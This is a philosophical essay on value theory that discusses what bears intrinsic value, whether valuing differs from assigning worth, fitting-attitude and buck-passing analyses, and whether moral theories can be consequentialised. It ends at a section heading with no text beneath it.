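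A trope is a particular instance of a property, such as the whiteness of this sheet of paper. On this view, the bearer might be the pleasantness of the friend's relief on Tuesday. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2002), in *Hedonism, Preferentialism, and Value Bearers*, finds this more plausible than attributing the value to a fact about the relief, because it would be odd to say that the pleasantness gets its value from the person who feels it. But he thinks that if the pleasantness is only an aspect of the relief, the relief feels good, not the aspect. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2003), in *Tropic of Value*, allow that tropes may have final value but doubt that the value of every object reduces to the value of tropes.

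The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö held that the bearers of intrinsic value are concrete events as Davidson understood them, so that events that happen at the same time and place are the same event. Ben Bradley objected with the case of Lucy, who is pleased that Linus is in pain. Her being pleased and her being pleased at his pain happen at the same time and place, so they are one event. Either both have the same value, or the value of the event changes with how we describe it. Tännsjö could accept that they have the same value and say that the event is bad because it is malicious. That is a reasonable verdict on Lucy, but it rules out treating her pleasure as something good that is distinct from her malice, which is bad.

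Feldman raised a different problem about events. Many philosophers think that whatever has intrinsic value has it necessarily. But if Bob is happy to degree 10 at nine in the evening, that same event might have happened earlier, or involved slightly less happiness and so had less value. The same problem applies to Mara's drive. It seems she might have made that same journey without promising anything, whereas a fact that includes the promise as a part could not have lacked it.

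Rønnow-Rasmussen gives a reason to keep some concrete bearers of value. A pleasant experience feels a certain way, which no abstract state of affairs does. If it is good that the experience occurs, he argues, that is because the experience itself is good. He concludes that experiences are among the things that have final value, not that they are the only ones.

### Chris's two lives

Ralph Wedgwood argues that abstract states of affairs bear value, since we can compare outcomes that never happen. We want to say that Chris's living to 85 in good health would be better than his dying at 55. At most one of these will happen, but Wedgwood thinks the comparison can be true only if both exist. States of affairs meet this requirement because they can exist without obtaining, unlike concrete lives, which exist only if someone lives them.

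Tucker replies that we are comparing the value each outcome *would* have if it obtained. This avoids giving value to anything that doesn't happen, but an example of Rønnow-Rasmussen's complicates it. Olof takes the train to Lund instead of the bus. If the bus journey he didn't take were a particular concrete event, there would be an answer to exactly when he would have boarded and whom he would have talked to. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks it implausible that all such questions have answers. By the same reasoning, there may be no single life that Chris would have led to 85, and so no single amount of value it would have had.

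The abstractionist has the same problem, because the state of affairs that Chris lives to 85 also covers many possible lives. Both sides can say that any healthy life of the kind Wedgwood describes would be better than an early death. On Wedgwood's view the comparison is about something that exists, but it is not clear that a comparison has to be, since the architect could compare houses that had not been built.

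### Tucker's case against abstractionism

Tucker agrees with the abstractionists that states of affairs have intrinsic value and that persons and properties don't. If Lucy herself were good because she was pleased, he argues, her value would change with her moods. He thinks persons have dignity instead. But unlike the abstractionists, he follows the Australian philosopher David Armstrong in taking states of affairs to be concrete facts, made up of particular things and their properties. On this view, the fact that Lucy is pleased has Lucy as a part, is located where she is and can cause things.

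Wedgwood described the restriction to abstract states as, at worst, harmless "housekeeping", but Tucker thinks it cuts us off from the good. A person's life, friendships and projects are concrete. If only abstract things have intrinsic value, then nothing that anyone has experienced or done has any, and the whole concrete world is no better than the state of affairs that there are stones. One might reply that a life is a type, since people wonder whether they would want to live theirs again. Tucker answers that he is concerned with the life he actually lives, which would not have existed without him.

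He offers three arguments. The first comes from Ross:

1. The state of affairs that everyone is happy exists whether or not it obtains.
2. Its intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties.
3. Whether it obtains is not one of its intrinsic properties.
4. It would be intrinsically good if it obtained.
5. So it is intrinsically good now, although many people are unhappy.

The conclusion sounds false, because "it is good that everyone is happy" implies that everyone is happy. An abstractionist could avoid it by rejecting Moore's claim that intrinsic value depends only on intrinsic properties, but few want to. It seems better to accept the conclusion and say that a good state of affairs adds nothing to the value of the world until it obtains. This is consistent, but it means that the most miserable world has as many good states of affairs as the happiest, and we care about which of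 them obtain. Calling a state of affairs good then comes close to saying that it would be good if it obtained, which is how Tucker thinks we should describe it.

The second argument is about representation. Put fully, it runs:

1. If abstractionism is true, only abstract representations have intrinsic value, and the concrete things they represent have none.
2. But abstract representations cannot have intrinsic value unless concrete things can.
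3. So, if anything has intrinsic value, abstractionism is false.

It would be strange if the state of affairs that Lucy is happy were good but her happiness were not, because the state of affairs adds nothing to her happiness. A good painting, by contrast, can be worth more than the dull field it depicts because the painter has added style or feeling.

An abstractionist might deny that states of affairs represent anything. On Jeff Speaks's theory, for example, the proposition that Lucy is pleased is the property of being such that Lucy is pleased, which either everything has or nothing has. Tucker replies that abstractionists have already denied that properties bear value. Abstractionists also explain "my life is good" as meaning that certain states of affairs *about* my life are good, which they can't say if states of affairs aren't about anything. One could instead call a state of affairs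 a way for Lucy to be, rather than a description of her. But a way for someone to be looks very much like a property, so the first reply applies again.

The third argument uses the idea of a truthmaker, the part of reality in virtue of which something is true:

1. If abstractionism is true, only abstract states of affairs have intrinsic value.
2. But abstract states of affairs get their value from the value of the concrete facts that make them obtain.
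3. So abstractionism is false.

Tucker supports the second premise by pointing out that everyone's being happy is better if there are countless people than if there is only one. The value seems to come from the concrete situation. An abstractionist can agree that the value depends on the situation but deny that the situation itself has value, since, as Rønnow-Rasmussen says, what makes a thing good need not be good. An abstractionist could also follow Zimmerman and give intrinsic value only to precise states of affairs, such as these particular people's being happy to these degrees. Tucker thinks it would be ad hoc to treat precise states differently from vague ones. But the value of everyone's being happy has a reason to vary, because that state leaves open how many people there are, while a fully precise state leaves no such detail open. This argument therefore seems weaker than the one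 about representation.

### Testing the paraphrases

Lemos objected that a view like Tucker's implies that some obvious truths are false. It would surely be better for someone to be pleased than for a billion people to suffer. Yet there is no concrete fact that *someone* is pleased, only the facts that Lucy is pleased, that Linus is pleased, and so on.

Tucker's answer uses minimal truthmakers. A fact is a minimal truthmaker for a claim if it makes the claim true and no smaller part of it does. The fact that Lucy is pleased is a minimal truthmaker for "someone is pleased". The larger fact that she is pleased and it is raining isn't one, because the rain isn't needed to make the claim true. On Tucker's account, Lemos's sentence means that any minimal truthmaker for "someone is pleased" would be better than any minimal truthmaker for "a billion people are suffering".

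This works well for Lemos's example, and it also gives sensible results when amounts matter. Suppose pleasures range in value from 1 to 100 and pieces of knowledge from 5 to 50. On Tucker's paraphrase, neither someone's being pleased nor someone's learning something is better than the other, since some pleasures are worth more than some pieces of knowledge and others less. That seems right, because we can't say which is better until we know how much of each there is.

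Claims about nobody's being pleased are harder to restate. Tucker doesn't believe in negative facts, so on his view nothing in the world makes it true that no one is pleased. He therefore restates the claim that somebody's being pleased would be better than nobody's being pleased, first as the claim that any minimal truthmaker for "someone is pleased" would be better than nothing, and then as the claim that any such truthmaker would have positive intrinsic value.

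But "it would be better for someone to be pleased than for no one to suffer" gets the same paraphrase. Tucker accepts this, because he thinks a paraphrase has to serve the purpose of the original sentence but need not have the same meaning. For example, we can replace talk of holes in a cheese with talk of regions that the cheese surrounds, though the sentences differ in meaning. It is doubtful that his paraphrase serves the original's purpose here. Someone in agony might deny that a stranger's mild pleasure would be better than an end to all suffering, while agreeing that the pleasure has positive value. Tucker can express her view by comparing two whole situations, one of which contains her agony, but not with the paraphrase he gives. Chisholm and Sosa's logic has a similar problem, since it treats someone's being pleased as good and nobody's being in pain as merely neutral.

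Tucker also considers the charge of hypocrisy, since he objected when abstractionists paraphrased claims about lives but now paraphrases claims about a billion people. He replies that when he calls his life good, he is plainly evaluating his life, but it is much less plain what we are evaluating when we say that it would be bad for a billion people to suffer. The distinction is fair, but it relies on our sense of what we are talking about, and an abstractionist such as Wedgwood may not share that sense.

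### Whether the two sides mean the same thing

Bradley suggested in 2006 that much of this dispute involves two concepts of value. Value in Moore's sense belongs to things like pleasure and knowledge, comes in amounts and should be promoted, while value in Kant's sense belongs to persons and determines how we should treat them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to keep the two apart. Kant says that rational beings have a value above all price. If this were an infinite amount of Moore's kind of value, our world would be the best possible merely because it contains rational beings, which Kant denied.

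On this proposal, someone can consistently say that states of affairs have value in Moore's sense and that persons have it in Kant's. The frying pan and the pen could also have a kind of value that differs from Moore's, but they don't fit Kant's concept very well. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that each of Napoleon's hats may be worth less if many survive, so the value of such objects seems to come in degrees, while Kantian respect does not. Tucker argues that if the pen had the Kantian kind of value, it would be worth as much as a person. We may therefore need a third concept for treasured objects, and it is unclear how many more we would need.

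### "Her keeping the promise was good"

Suppose that keeping a promise can have final value, which a hedonist would deny. The theories then disagree about what was good when Mara kept hers:

| View | What was good |
|---|---|
| Geach | Her act, as a human act |
| Butchvarov | The property of keeping one's promises |
| Chisholm and Feldman | An abstract state of affairs, which would have existed even if she had stayed at home |
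| Ross and Lemos | The fact that she kept her promise |
| Tucker | A concrete fact, with Mara as a part |
| Tropes | This one instance of promise-keeping |
| Tännsjö | The drive, which was also a use of petrol |
| Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen | Possibly the drive itself, because of the earlier promise |

English grammar doesn't settle whether the bearers of value are abstract or concrete. "Her keeping of the promise" sounds like an event, which might take forty minutes, while "that she kept her promise" sounds like a fact, which takes no time. "Her keeping the promise" can mean either. The popular definition, which calls actions abstract objects, fits Chisholm's view best, although Butchvarov and Lemos would also assign the value to something abstract.

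A broken promise is a harder case for Tucker. Suppose Mara promised to drive her friend at nine but works her shift instead, and that this is bad even though her friend gets another lift and never minds. There is no negative fact that she did not drive, but Tucker holds that truths about existing people need something in the world to make them true, so he can point to what she did instead. Her promise to drive at nine and her being at work at nine could form a whole that is bad although neither part is. If she had stayed in bed, a different whole would have been bad. Yet the wrong seems to be the same in both cases, and it had nothing to do with work or bed. Chisholm can say more simply that it was bad that she promised to drive and did not, but he must then attribute the badness to something that would have existed even if she had driven.

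## Whether valuing is the same as assigning worth, 1939 to today

Chisholm and Tucker disagree about what was good when Mara kept her promise, but someone could accept either answer without caring about promises. Suppose Mara also sits on a panel that awards public money to the arts. She sincerely rates opera 9 out of 10 and can explain what the singers achieve and why audiences keep returning. But she never goes, feels nothing when she hears it, and would mind its disappearance only for other people's sake. She has assigned worth to opera, yet it would be odd to say that she values it. If so, the popular definition of valuing as "putting value" to things is wrong.

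### Prizing and appraising

The American philosopher John Dewey noticed in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that "to value" can mean to prize something or to appraise it. To prize something is to hold it dear, and to appraise it is to rate it against other things, as an estate agent rates a house. Mara appraises opera highly but does not prize it. A widower who can't part with his wife's gardening shoes prizes them, though he may never have compared them with anything else.

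Dewey did not want people to keep prizing and appraising apart. He discussed Charles Lamb's comic essay on the origin of roast pork, in which villagers discover the taste when a house burns down with pigs inside, then burn down more houses whenever they want some. Dewey thought this would not be absurd if the worth of an end were unrelated to what it took to reach it. Someone who appraises the means will soon want pork cooked some other way. Appraising can therefore change what people prize, but Mara's case suggests that it doesn't always.

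### Wanting and wanting to want

If prizing is not appraising, it might be desire. Ehrenfels thought that things have value for people because people desire them, but the American philosopher Gary Watson gave examples in "Free Agency" (1975) of people who desire what they do not value. A squash player, humiliated by a defeat, wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. A mother, worn out by her screaming child, feels an urge to drown it in the bath. A function that measured only the strength of desire would give both acts a positive score to weigh against the reasons for not doing them, but Watson's point is that neither person sees any reason in favour of the act.

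Watson held that a person values what she would judge, in a cool and honest moment, to belong to a good life. This makes valuing a kind of judging, so Mara values opera if she judges that it belongs in a good life. In 1987 he withdrew the claim, because a person can fail to value what she judges to be good.

The American philosopher David Lewis also explained valuing in terms of desire, but he held that to value something is to desire to desire it. His example is an addict who craves his drug but hates the craving. The addict doesn't want to be sober, but he wishes he did, so on Lewis's account he values sobriety. Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted 1999) uses this account of valuing to explain what values are. Something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, by which Lewis meant the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance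 with it. To find out whether a life of solitude is a value, we would have to imagine it thoroughly, including the tedious parts.

On Lewis's account, Mara values opera if she wishes she wanted to hear it, even if she never acts on the wish. That seems too broad, because many people wish they were keen on exercise, and we would hesitate to say they value it. Mara might also wish for a taste for opera only because her employer promotes people who have one, though a follower of Lewis can answer that she has to want the desire for its own sake. If she has no such wish, she doesn't value opera on this account either, although she still gives it 9. So Lewis's theory separates valuing from assigning worth at least as firmly as Dewey's does.

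### Judging something good without being moved

Someone who judges an action good but doesn't want to do it may be irrational. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium by Michael Smith, David Lewis and Mark Johnston, Smith quotes Michael Stocker as saying that someone who is tired, ill or in despair may see all the good there is to win or save but lack the will to pursue it. Smith thinks evaluation and motivation are still linked in such cases. He holds that a person who judges an action desirable either has some motive to do it or is irrational, and he counts the effect of depression as this kind of irrationality.

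Smith's principle doesn't imply that Mara is irrational, because she judges that opera is good, not that it is desirable for her to go. There are more good art forms than anyone could follow. It would be more plausible to call her irrational if she judged that it would be good to drive her friend to hospital and then felt no inclination at all to do it.

Smith also takes up a challenge from the British philosopher Philippa Foot. Etiquette requires a third-person reply to a letter written in the third person. Someone can know this, and correctly say that a first-person reply breaks the rule, without wanting to comply. Smith describes this as the difference between recognising a norm and embracing it. Assigning worth often requires only recognition. A judge at a dog show can score every terrier accurately by the breed standard while thinking dog shows are silly. Mara goes further when she gives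 her 9, because she believes that opera really is good and not merely that it meets the panel's criteria. So there are at least three conditions to distinguish: applying a standard, believing that a thing is good, and valuing it.

Believing and wanting would come together again if a desire simply were a belief about goodness. *Desire Expectation Invariance* examines this "desire-as-belief" thesis, on which a rational person desires a proposition exactly to the degree that she believes it to be good. Lewis, who formulated the thesis, argued that it conflicts with decision theory. Let A be the proposition that Mara drives, and G the proposition that her driving would be good. The thesis is then

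des(A) = P(G)

In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of A is an average over the ways A could be true, given that it is true. Learning A doesn't change this average. The desire-as-belief thesis equates A's desirability with P(G), so P(G) must also stay the same when Mara learns A. But learning A can change P(G). Suppose A and G are independent and each has a probability of 1/2, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. Mara first learns that at least one of the two is true. Three equally likely combinations remain, and G is true in two of them, so P(G) is 2/3. If she then learns A, only two combinations remain and P(G) falls to 1/2. Under the thesis, her desire for A must fall with it, although Jeffrey's theory requires that desire to stay the same.

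One can question the assumption that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. *Desire Expectation Invariance* drops it and still refutes every version of the thesis with only two levels of goodness. If goodness has many levels, rational desire can match a person's expectation of goodness, provided that the propositions about value do not have fixed contents. This repair is hard to accept for anyone who hoped to identify wanting something with believing that V gives it a certain score, because such a score was supposed to have one settled meaning.

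### What else valuing includes

Samuel Scheffler, whose collection *Equality and Tradition* (2010) includes an essay on the nature of valuing, treats it as a syndrome of several attitudes at once. He holds that someone who values a thing for more than its usefulness has to meet four conditions:

- She believes that it is good, valuable or worthy.
- She is liable to various emotions about it, depending on the circumstances.
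- She tends to experience these emotions as merited.
- In relevant situations, she tends to treat considerations about it as reasons for action.

Mara values her friend in this sense. She thinks well of him, worries when he is ill, regards the worry as appropriate, and treats his need for a lift as a reason to drive him. The third condition, that she regards the feeling as appropriate, excludes some strong feelings. If she were still jealous over a man she left years ago but thought the jealousy ridiculous, it would not be a way of valuing him. She thinks well of opera but meets none of the other conditions for valuing it.

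Perhaps the first condition is not necessary. A man brought up to think dancing worthless may still think so, yet dance every Saturday with delight, miss it when he is injured and rearrange his work around it. Scheffler could reply that nobody behaves like this without believing, at some level, that dancing is good. That may be true of many people, but if the only evidence for the hidden belief is the delight and the rearranged work, it is hard to see what the belief adds to them.

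Another approach doesn't require any single essential ingredient. In a sketch that downes.ca (2024) reposted, the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that to value something is to be disposed to act and react in a characteristic pattern. He contrasts this with the idea that a person who values X has a representation of "X is good" stored in her head. On his view, the dancer can value dancing because most of the pattern is there. His view also allows that people can half value something, as Mara would if she began to look forward to the panel's nights at the opera but still never bought a ticket. A list of stored scores would be much closer to the kind of representation that Schwitzgebel considers inessential.

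### Respect, love, use and appreciation

The pattern also differs from one valuable thing to another. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that people value things in several ways, including use, respect, appreciation, consideration and love. Mara uses her car, appreciates a painting, respects a stranger's wish to be left alone and loves her friend. Each way of valuing has its own standards. If Mara treated her friend like her car, and replaced him when he became too much trouble, she would be valuing him in the wrong way, however much worth she assigned to him.

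This bears on the dispute about what has value. Rabinowicz points out that we can admire a person but not a state of affairs, and rejoice in a state of affairs but not in a person. If there are many ways of valuing, there may be as many kinds of thing to value. Anderson went further. She thought it makes sense to care about most states of affairs only because it makes sense to care about the people, animals and things they involve. For example, Mara is glad that her friend reached the hospital because she cares about *him*.

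In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that valuing friendship is different from trying to produce more of it. A person who values friendship sees reasons to be loyal to her friends, spend time with them and take an interest in their lives. She may also think it good that other people have friends. But if she betrayed one friend to make two new ones, nobody would take this as a sign of how much she valued friendship. Scanlon concluded that understanding a thing's value often involves knowing *how* to value it as well as how valuable it is, and a single amount of worth measures only how valuable it is.

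A defender of the function V can reply that we can still rank all these responses, for example by strength. Mara's love for her friend is stronger than her fondness for the car. This works fairly well for responses of the same kind, since people do love one person more than another, but less well across kinds. There seems to be no answer to whether Mara respects her doctor more strongly than she enjoys cherries.

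The more promising way is to look at what the responses lead her to choose. She would sell the car to pay for her friend's operation and give up a holiday to mend the car, so we can rank the friend's health above the car and the car above the holiday. Choices supply a common measure even where feelings do not. We can treat betrayal the same way by giving the act itself a low score, so that a person who refuses to betray one friend for the sake of two is choosing the highest-ranked option.

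But many ways of valuing lead to the same choice. Mara might refuse to sell a letter from her friend out of love, out of respect for his privacy, or because she expects it to fetch more next year. If she turns down £500, her refusal looks the same in all three cases. We could tell them apart by asking about more choices, such as whether she would sell if he gave permission or if the price began to fall. With enough questions, a ranking of her preferences might reproduce everything she would do. It would still leave out what she feels when she has nothing to decide. If her friend died, her grief would not be a choice, but it would be among the plainest signs that she valued him.

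The ranking also does not show what Mara is responding to. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, finds a similar gap in Lewis's views. Lewis thought that rational people maximise expected value, given their beliefs, but he rejected consequentialism "as everyday ethics" and connected morality with honour, loyalty and affection. Nolan guesses that Lewis would condemn someone who stole from friends and family until they were destitute and gave the money to an effective charity, even if the charity did more good than the theft did harm. On this view, a loyal and rational person maximises some quantity other than the moral good she expects to produce. Calling that quantity "value" means only that she ranks her options consistently. She might rank them as she does because she values her family in Anderson's sense, or because she fears legal action from their solicitor.

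### Explaining worth through valuing

If valuing is something other than assigning worth, one can try to explain worth in terms of valuing. Many philosophers now defend this approach, an early form of which is Brentano's definition of the good as what it is correct to love. In its general form, the fitting-attitude analysis is:

x is valuable if and only if, and because, it is fitting to value x.

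"Fitting" here means that x merits the attitude or is worthy of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* makes parallel claims about more specific kinds of worth, for example that people are admirable because it is fitting to admire them. For Rabinowicz, one thing is better than another if it is fitting to favour it more, and two things are equally good if it is fitting to favour them equally. Two things are "on a par" if it is permissible to favour the first more and also permissible to favour the second more. Mara's promise and her gift to charity might be on a par, a relation that no pair of numbers could represent.

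Lewis also explained values through valuing, but he asked what we *would* value under ideal conditions, while a fitting-attitude theorist asks what *merits* being valued. Lewis admitted that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that if we had been differently disposed, different things would have been values. Even if everyone would have admired cruelty under ideal conditions, a fitting-attitude theorist can still say that cruelty would not have merited admiration.

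The analysis gives the popular definition a new reading. When Mara calls opera valuable, she claims that it merits a certain response. She isn't creating its worth, like the shopkeeper pricing a loaf, or simply recording it, like the surveyor measuring a hill. She can make this claim without having the response herself, which explains how her 9 can be both sincere and correct. It also raises the question of whether she is at fault for not valuing what merits it. If "fitting" meant "required", everyone would constantly be failing to love strangers and to appreciate art they have never heard of. It seems better to say that valuing opera would be a good response, but that ignoring it isn't necessarily a bad one.

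Some attitudes are fitting only for certain people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts what is awesome, which merits awe from anyone, with what is shameful, which merits shame mainly from the person who did it. The same action often merits different attitudes from different people. Nye, in *The Wrong Kind of Reasons*, describes the view that an act is blameworthy if the agent ought to feel guilty and other people are justified in resenting it. If Mara breaks her promise for no good reason, her guilt and her friend's resentment are both fitting, and neither could replace the other. A function that returned only −50 for the act would not specify which attitude is fitting for whom.

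The analysis may seem backwards, since a thing's being valuable seems to be what makes it fitting to value. One argument for explaining value by fittingness is that it requires fewer basic properties. If admirability explained why it is fitting to admire someone, and lovability why it is fitting to love someone, we would need a separate basic property for every attitude. The fitting-attitude theorist needs only one relation, fittingness, and a list of attitudes. A rival could try to keep the theory just as simple by saying that an attitude is fitting when having it is good, but it is fitting to be bored by a boring lecture, and being bored doesn't seem good.

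### The danger of a circle

W. D. Ross objected in 1939 that admiring something includes thinking it good. If so, explaining goodness as what it is fitting to admire is circular, because it explains goodness partly as what it is fitting to think good. A. C. Ewing, whose *The Definition of Good* (1947) defined the good as the fitting object of a "pro attitude", replied that we can admire a thing directly for its ordinary qualities. Someone who sees a stranger run into a burning house may admire her for what she is doing without first thinking that her act is good.

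Ewing's reply means that a fitting-attitude theorist can't simply adopt Scheffler's account of valuing, because its first condition is a belief that the thing is good, valuable or worthy. Calling opera valuable would then mean that it is fitting to believe opera valuable and to have certain feelings about it, which is the circle Ross described. The theorist could use only Scheffler's other three conditions, or choose an account that mentions no evaluative beliefs, such as Lewis's. David Wiggins instead accepted the circle and argued that explaining value through human feelings can still be informative.

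Without the belief, it is hard to say what positive responses such as respect, love, delight and protection have in common, and why pondering something is not one of them, without mentioning value. Bykvist (2009), in *No good fit*, complains that philosophers have paid too little attention to identifying the relevant attitudes. Anderson's point that people respect, love and use things in quite different ways makes this harder. Yet even this variety of responses may not be enough to distinguish every value. Roger Crisp observed that grace and delicacy are different values, yet the fitting responses to a graceful vase and a delicate one seem to be the same. An analysis that distinguishes values by the responses they merit would then treat the two as one value, unless it also mentioned the features that merit those responses.

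### Scanlon's buck-passing account

Scanlon stated the analysis in terms of reasons. On his account, for a thing to be valuable is for it to have *other* properties that provide reasons to respond to it in certain ways. In his example, a resort's pleasantness is a reason to visit it, but its goodness is not a second reason, because to call the resort good is only to say that it has properties, such as pleasantness, that give us reasons. The account is called "buck-passing" because these properties, rather than value itself, provide the reasons.

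According to the account, things are valuable because there are reasons to value them, and their being valuable is not itself one of those reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the first claim does not entail the second, so someone can accept the first and reject the second.

The second claim prevents another kind of double counting. Suppose the fact that driving would relieve her friend's pain gives Mara a reason of weight 10 to drive. If the goodness of driving gave her another reason of weight 10, noticing that her first reason made the drive good would double the case for it. But it seems wrong that goodness gives no reason at all. If a trusted critic tells Mara only that an opera is good, she has some reason to go. Rabinowicz answers that the opera's being good is evidence of other reasons but adds nothing to them. Once she learns that those reasons are the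 music and the staging, the critic's verdict adds nothing further. On this view, V summarizes an action's other features and should never be counted alongside them.

### The demon who wants admiration

Suppose that a demon will kill Mara unless she admires him. He is not at all admirable, but his threat seems an excellent reason to admire him. The buck-passing account then appears to give the wrong result:

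1. Someone is admirable if he has properties that give people reasons to admire him.
2. The demon has such a property, since he will kill those who don't.
3. So the demon is admirable.

In Crisp's version, a demon threatens to kill you unless you value a cup of mud. In the reverse case, a demon would kill anyone who admired kindness. People might then lack sufficient reason to admire it, but kindness would be no less admirable. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem, because the threat seems to be a reason for the attitude that is unrelated to the worth of its object.

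Some defenders say the threat is a reason only to *want* to admire the demon, or to do whatever might bring the admiration about, such as taking a pill. This fits the fact that Mara couldn't start admiring him just by deciding to. But the threat does seem to count in favour of the admiration itself, so they need to explain why it doesn't. A common explanation is that a fact is a reason for an attitude only if a person could have the attitude for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample adapted from Mark Schroeder. Nate loves successful surprise parties and hates unsuccessful ones, and there is a surprise party for him next door. It would be good for him to go, so a buck-passer should say there is a reason for him to want to go. Yet he can't want to go for that reason, because once he knows about the party it will no longer surprise him.

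Others accept that the threat is a reason and try to separate it from reasons that bear on worth. One proposal is that the right kind of reason concerns the object of the attitude and the wrong kind concerns the attitude itself. The mud fits this proposal, since the reason to value it is the benefit of doing so. The demon who wants admiration doesn't fit, because his readiness to kill is a fact about him, and he is the object of the admiration. Another proposal is that the right kind of reason shows that the attitude represents its object accurately. If admiration represents people as admirable, the demon's threat is the wrong kind of reason because it doesn't show that he is admirable. But this proposal relies on the idea of being admirable, which the theory was meant to explain.

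The most direct solution is to stop explaining worth through reasons and take fittingness as basic. McHugh and Way recommend this in *Fittingness First* and then explain reasons in terms of fittingness. On their approach, the demon's threat might give Mara a very good reason to admire him, or even make it true that she ought to, but he still does not merit her admiration. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen have complained that they lack a clear grasp of fittingness apart from such theories. The complaint seems too strong, because people ordinarily distinguish a funny joke from a boss's joke that it would be wise to laugh at. But being able to draw the distinction doesn't explain it, and an opponent may suspect that "merits admiration" is just another way of saying "admirable".

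The example also separates valuing from assigning worth, independently of these solutions. If the demon demanded a score of 10 out of 10, Mara could immediately write it down and mean it as her official verdict. She would have assigned him the number as a shopkeeper assigns a price, but she could not admire him so easily.

### A friend and a stranger

Comparisons raise a different problem, which Ewing noticed in 1939. Suppose that Mara's friend and a stranger are both drowning, she can save only one, and they differ in no other way. The two rescues seem equally good, but it seems fitting for Mara to prefer that her friend survive. If one outcome is better than another whenever it is fitting to prefer it, her friend's rescue is better after all.

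Jonas Olson treats it as another case of the wrong kind of reason. He says Mara's friendship gives her a reason to prefer her friend's rescue but does not make the preference fitting. This is less convincing than the same claim about the demon, because a threat has no bearing on whether the demon deserves admiration, while a friendship does seem to make a friend's life worth special concern from Mara. Michael Smith, who also defends a fitting-attitude view, avoids the problem by holding that all betterness is relative to a person. Her friend's rescue is then better relative to Mara, the stranger's rescue is better relative to the stranger's own friends, and there is no further question of which is better overall. But most philosophers think there is such a question, and that the two rescues are equally good.

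### Goods that nobody could value

Bykvist considered a world with happy egrets but no past, present or future beings capable of valuing anything. The egrets' pleasure seems good, but nobody could fittingly value it, so the analysis seems to imply that it has no value.

The usual reply is that it can be fitting for *us* to value the egrets' pleasure even though we don't live in their world, as we do now when we think that such a world would be better than one of bare rock. This reply limits which attitudes can count. We can't be glad that there are happy egrets and no valuing beings, because being glad of something involves believing it is so, and our own existence shows that it isn't. But we can prefer that world to the bare rock without believing that it exists. The reply therefore works best if preference is among the attitudes that matter, and is less useful to someone who thinks, like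 the early Meinong, that value-feelings respond to what a person believes to be so.

R. A. Rowland suggests revising the analysis so that a thing is good if valuing it *would* be called for in a world with beings who could value it. We then consider the nearest world in which someone comes across the egrets, where her pleasure at theirs would surely be fitting. Andrew Reisner objects with the case of something that is good as long as nobody in its world values it and becomes bad as soon as anybody does. If its world already contains people who could value it, that world is the nearest one to consider, and the thing would no longer merit valuing if they valued it. Reisner concludes that it can't be fitting for them to value it, though it is good. One reply is that we could still value it from outside its world, as we value the egrets' pleasure, without making it bad. Reisner rejects this reply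 too, while Rowland defends it and also disputes the principle that a thing must still merit valuing once someone values it.

If the egrets' pleasure is good, then the world contains worth that nobody in it has assigned. This counts against reading "assigning worth" in the popular definition as setting worth, the shopkeeper's sense. It can still mean recording worth, the surveyor's sense, because we can record from here that the pleasure is good. A fitting-attitude theorist can agree, provided that we are recording how it would be fitting to respond to the birds, not how anyone actually responds.

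## Whether every moral theory can be written as a ranking, 1982 to today

A ranking can reproduce a loyal friend's choices by placing betrayal low enough. Since the 1980s, philosophers have asked whether every moral theory can be written as a ranking in this way. If so, a function that assigns worth can reproduce Kant's or Ross's verdicts as well as Mill's, and accepting such a function doesn't commit anyone to a particular view of what is right.

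Philosophers call this rewriting "consequentialising". An act-consequentialist holds that an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. To consequentialise a theory of another kind, we can proceed in three steps:

1. List the theory's verdicts about which acts it permits and forbids.
2. Describe each outcome so that it includes the act itself and anything else the theory treats as relevant.
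3. Rank the outcomes so that, in every choice, the permitted acts come first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates this with the view that right acts are those that accord with God's will, and that God wills people to keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above those in which she breaks one. The same lies and murders are wrong under both theories, but a lie is wrong under the first because God wills people not to lie, and under the second because its outcome ranks too low.

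### Sen's relative rankings

Suppose a gangster will kill five strangers unless Mara kills a sixth, and a moral rule forbids her to do it. If every killing has a value of −1, killing the stranger scores −1 and refusing scores −5, so she ought to kill. Counting killings as bad is therefore not enough to reproduce the rule. We could give Mara's killing a value of −10, so that refusing ranks higher, but it is hard to believe that her killing one stranger would be ten times as bad as the gangster killing another.

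The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen suggested a way round this in "Rights and Agency" (1982). Until then, as Hammerton (2020) notes, consequentialists had assumed that the value of an outcome does not vary with the position of the person judging it. Sen considered letting it vary. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, explains that a consequence-based morality gives each person a function of states of affairs to maximise. The morality is "evaluator neutral" if everyone gets the same function and "evaluator relative" if different people get different ones. V then needs a second input, the person doing the ranking. If each person counts their own killings at −10 and other people's at −1, we get:

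| Who is ranking | Mara kills one | Mara refuses and the gangster kills five |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | −10 | −5 |
| The gangster | −1 | −50 |
| A bystander | −1 | −5 |

Mara ought to refuse to kill, although a bystander would rank her killing someone above her refusing. The gangster would too, but he could do better than either by leaving everyone alone.

Relative rankings need not treat people arbitrarily. In one of Regan's examples, Jones ought to help his own son before Smith's, while Smith ought to do the reverse. If we describe the act as helping one's own child, both ought to do the same thing. A theory would be arbitrary if it required Jones to care about wilderness and Smith to ignore it, with no difference between them to explain this. Mara and the gangster are like the two fathers, since each gives extra weight to their own killings.

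### A recipe for any theory

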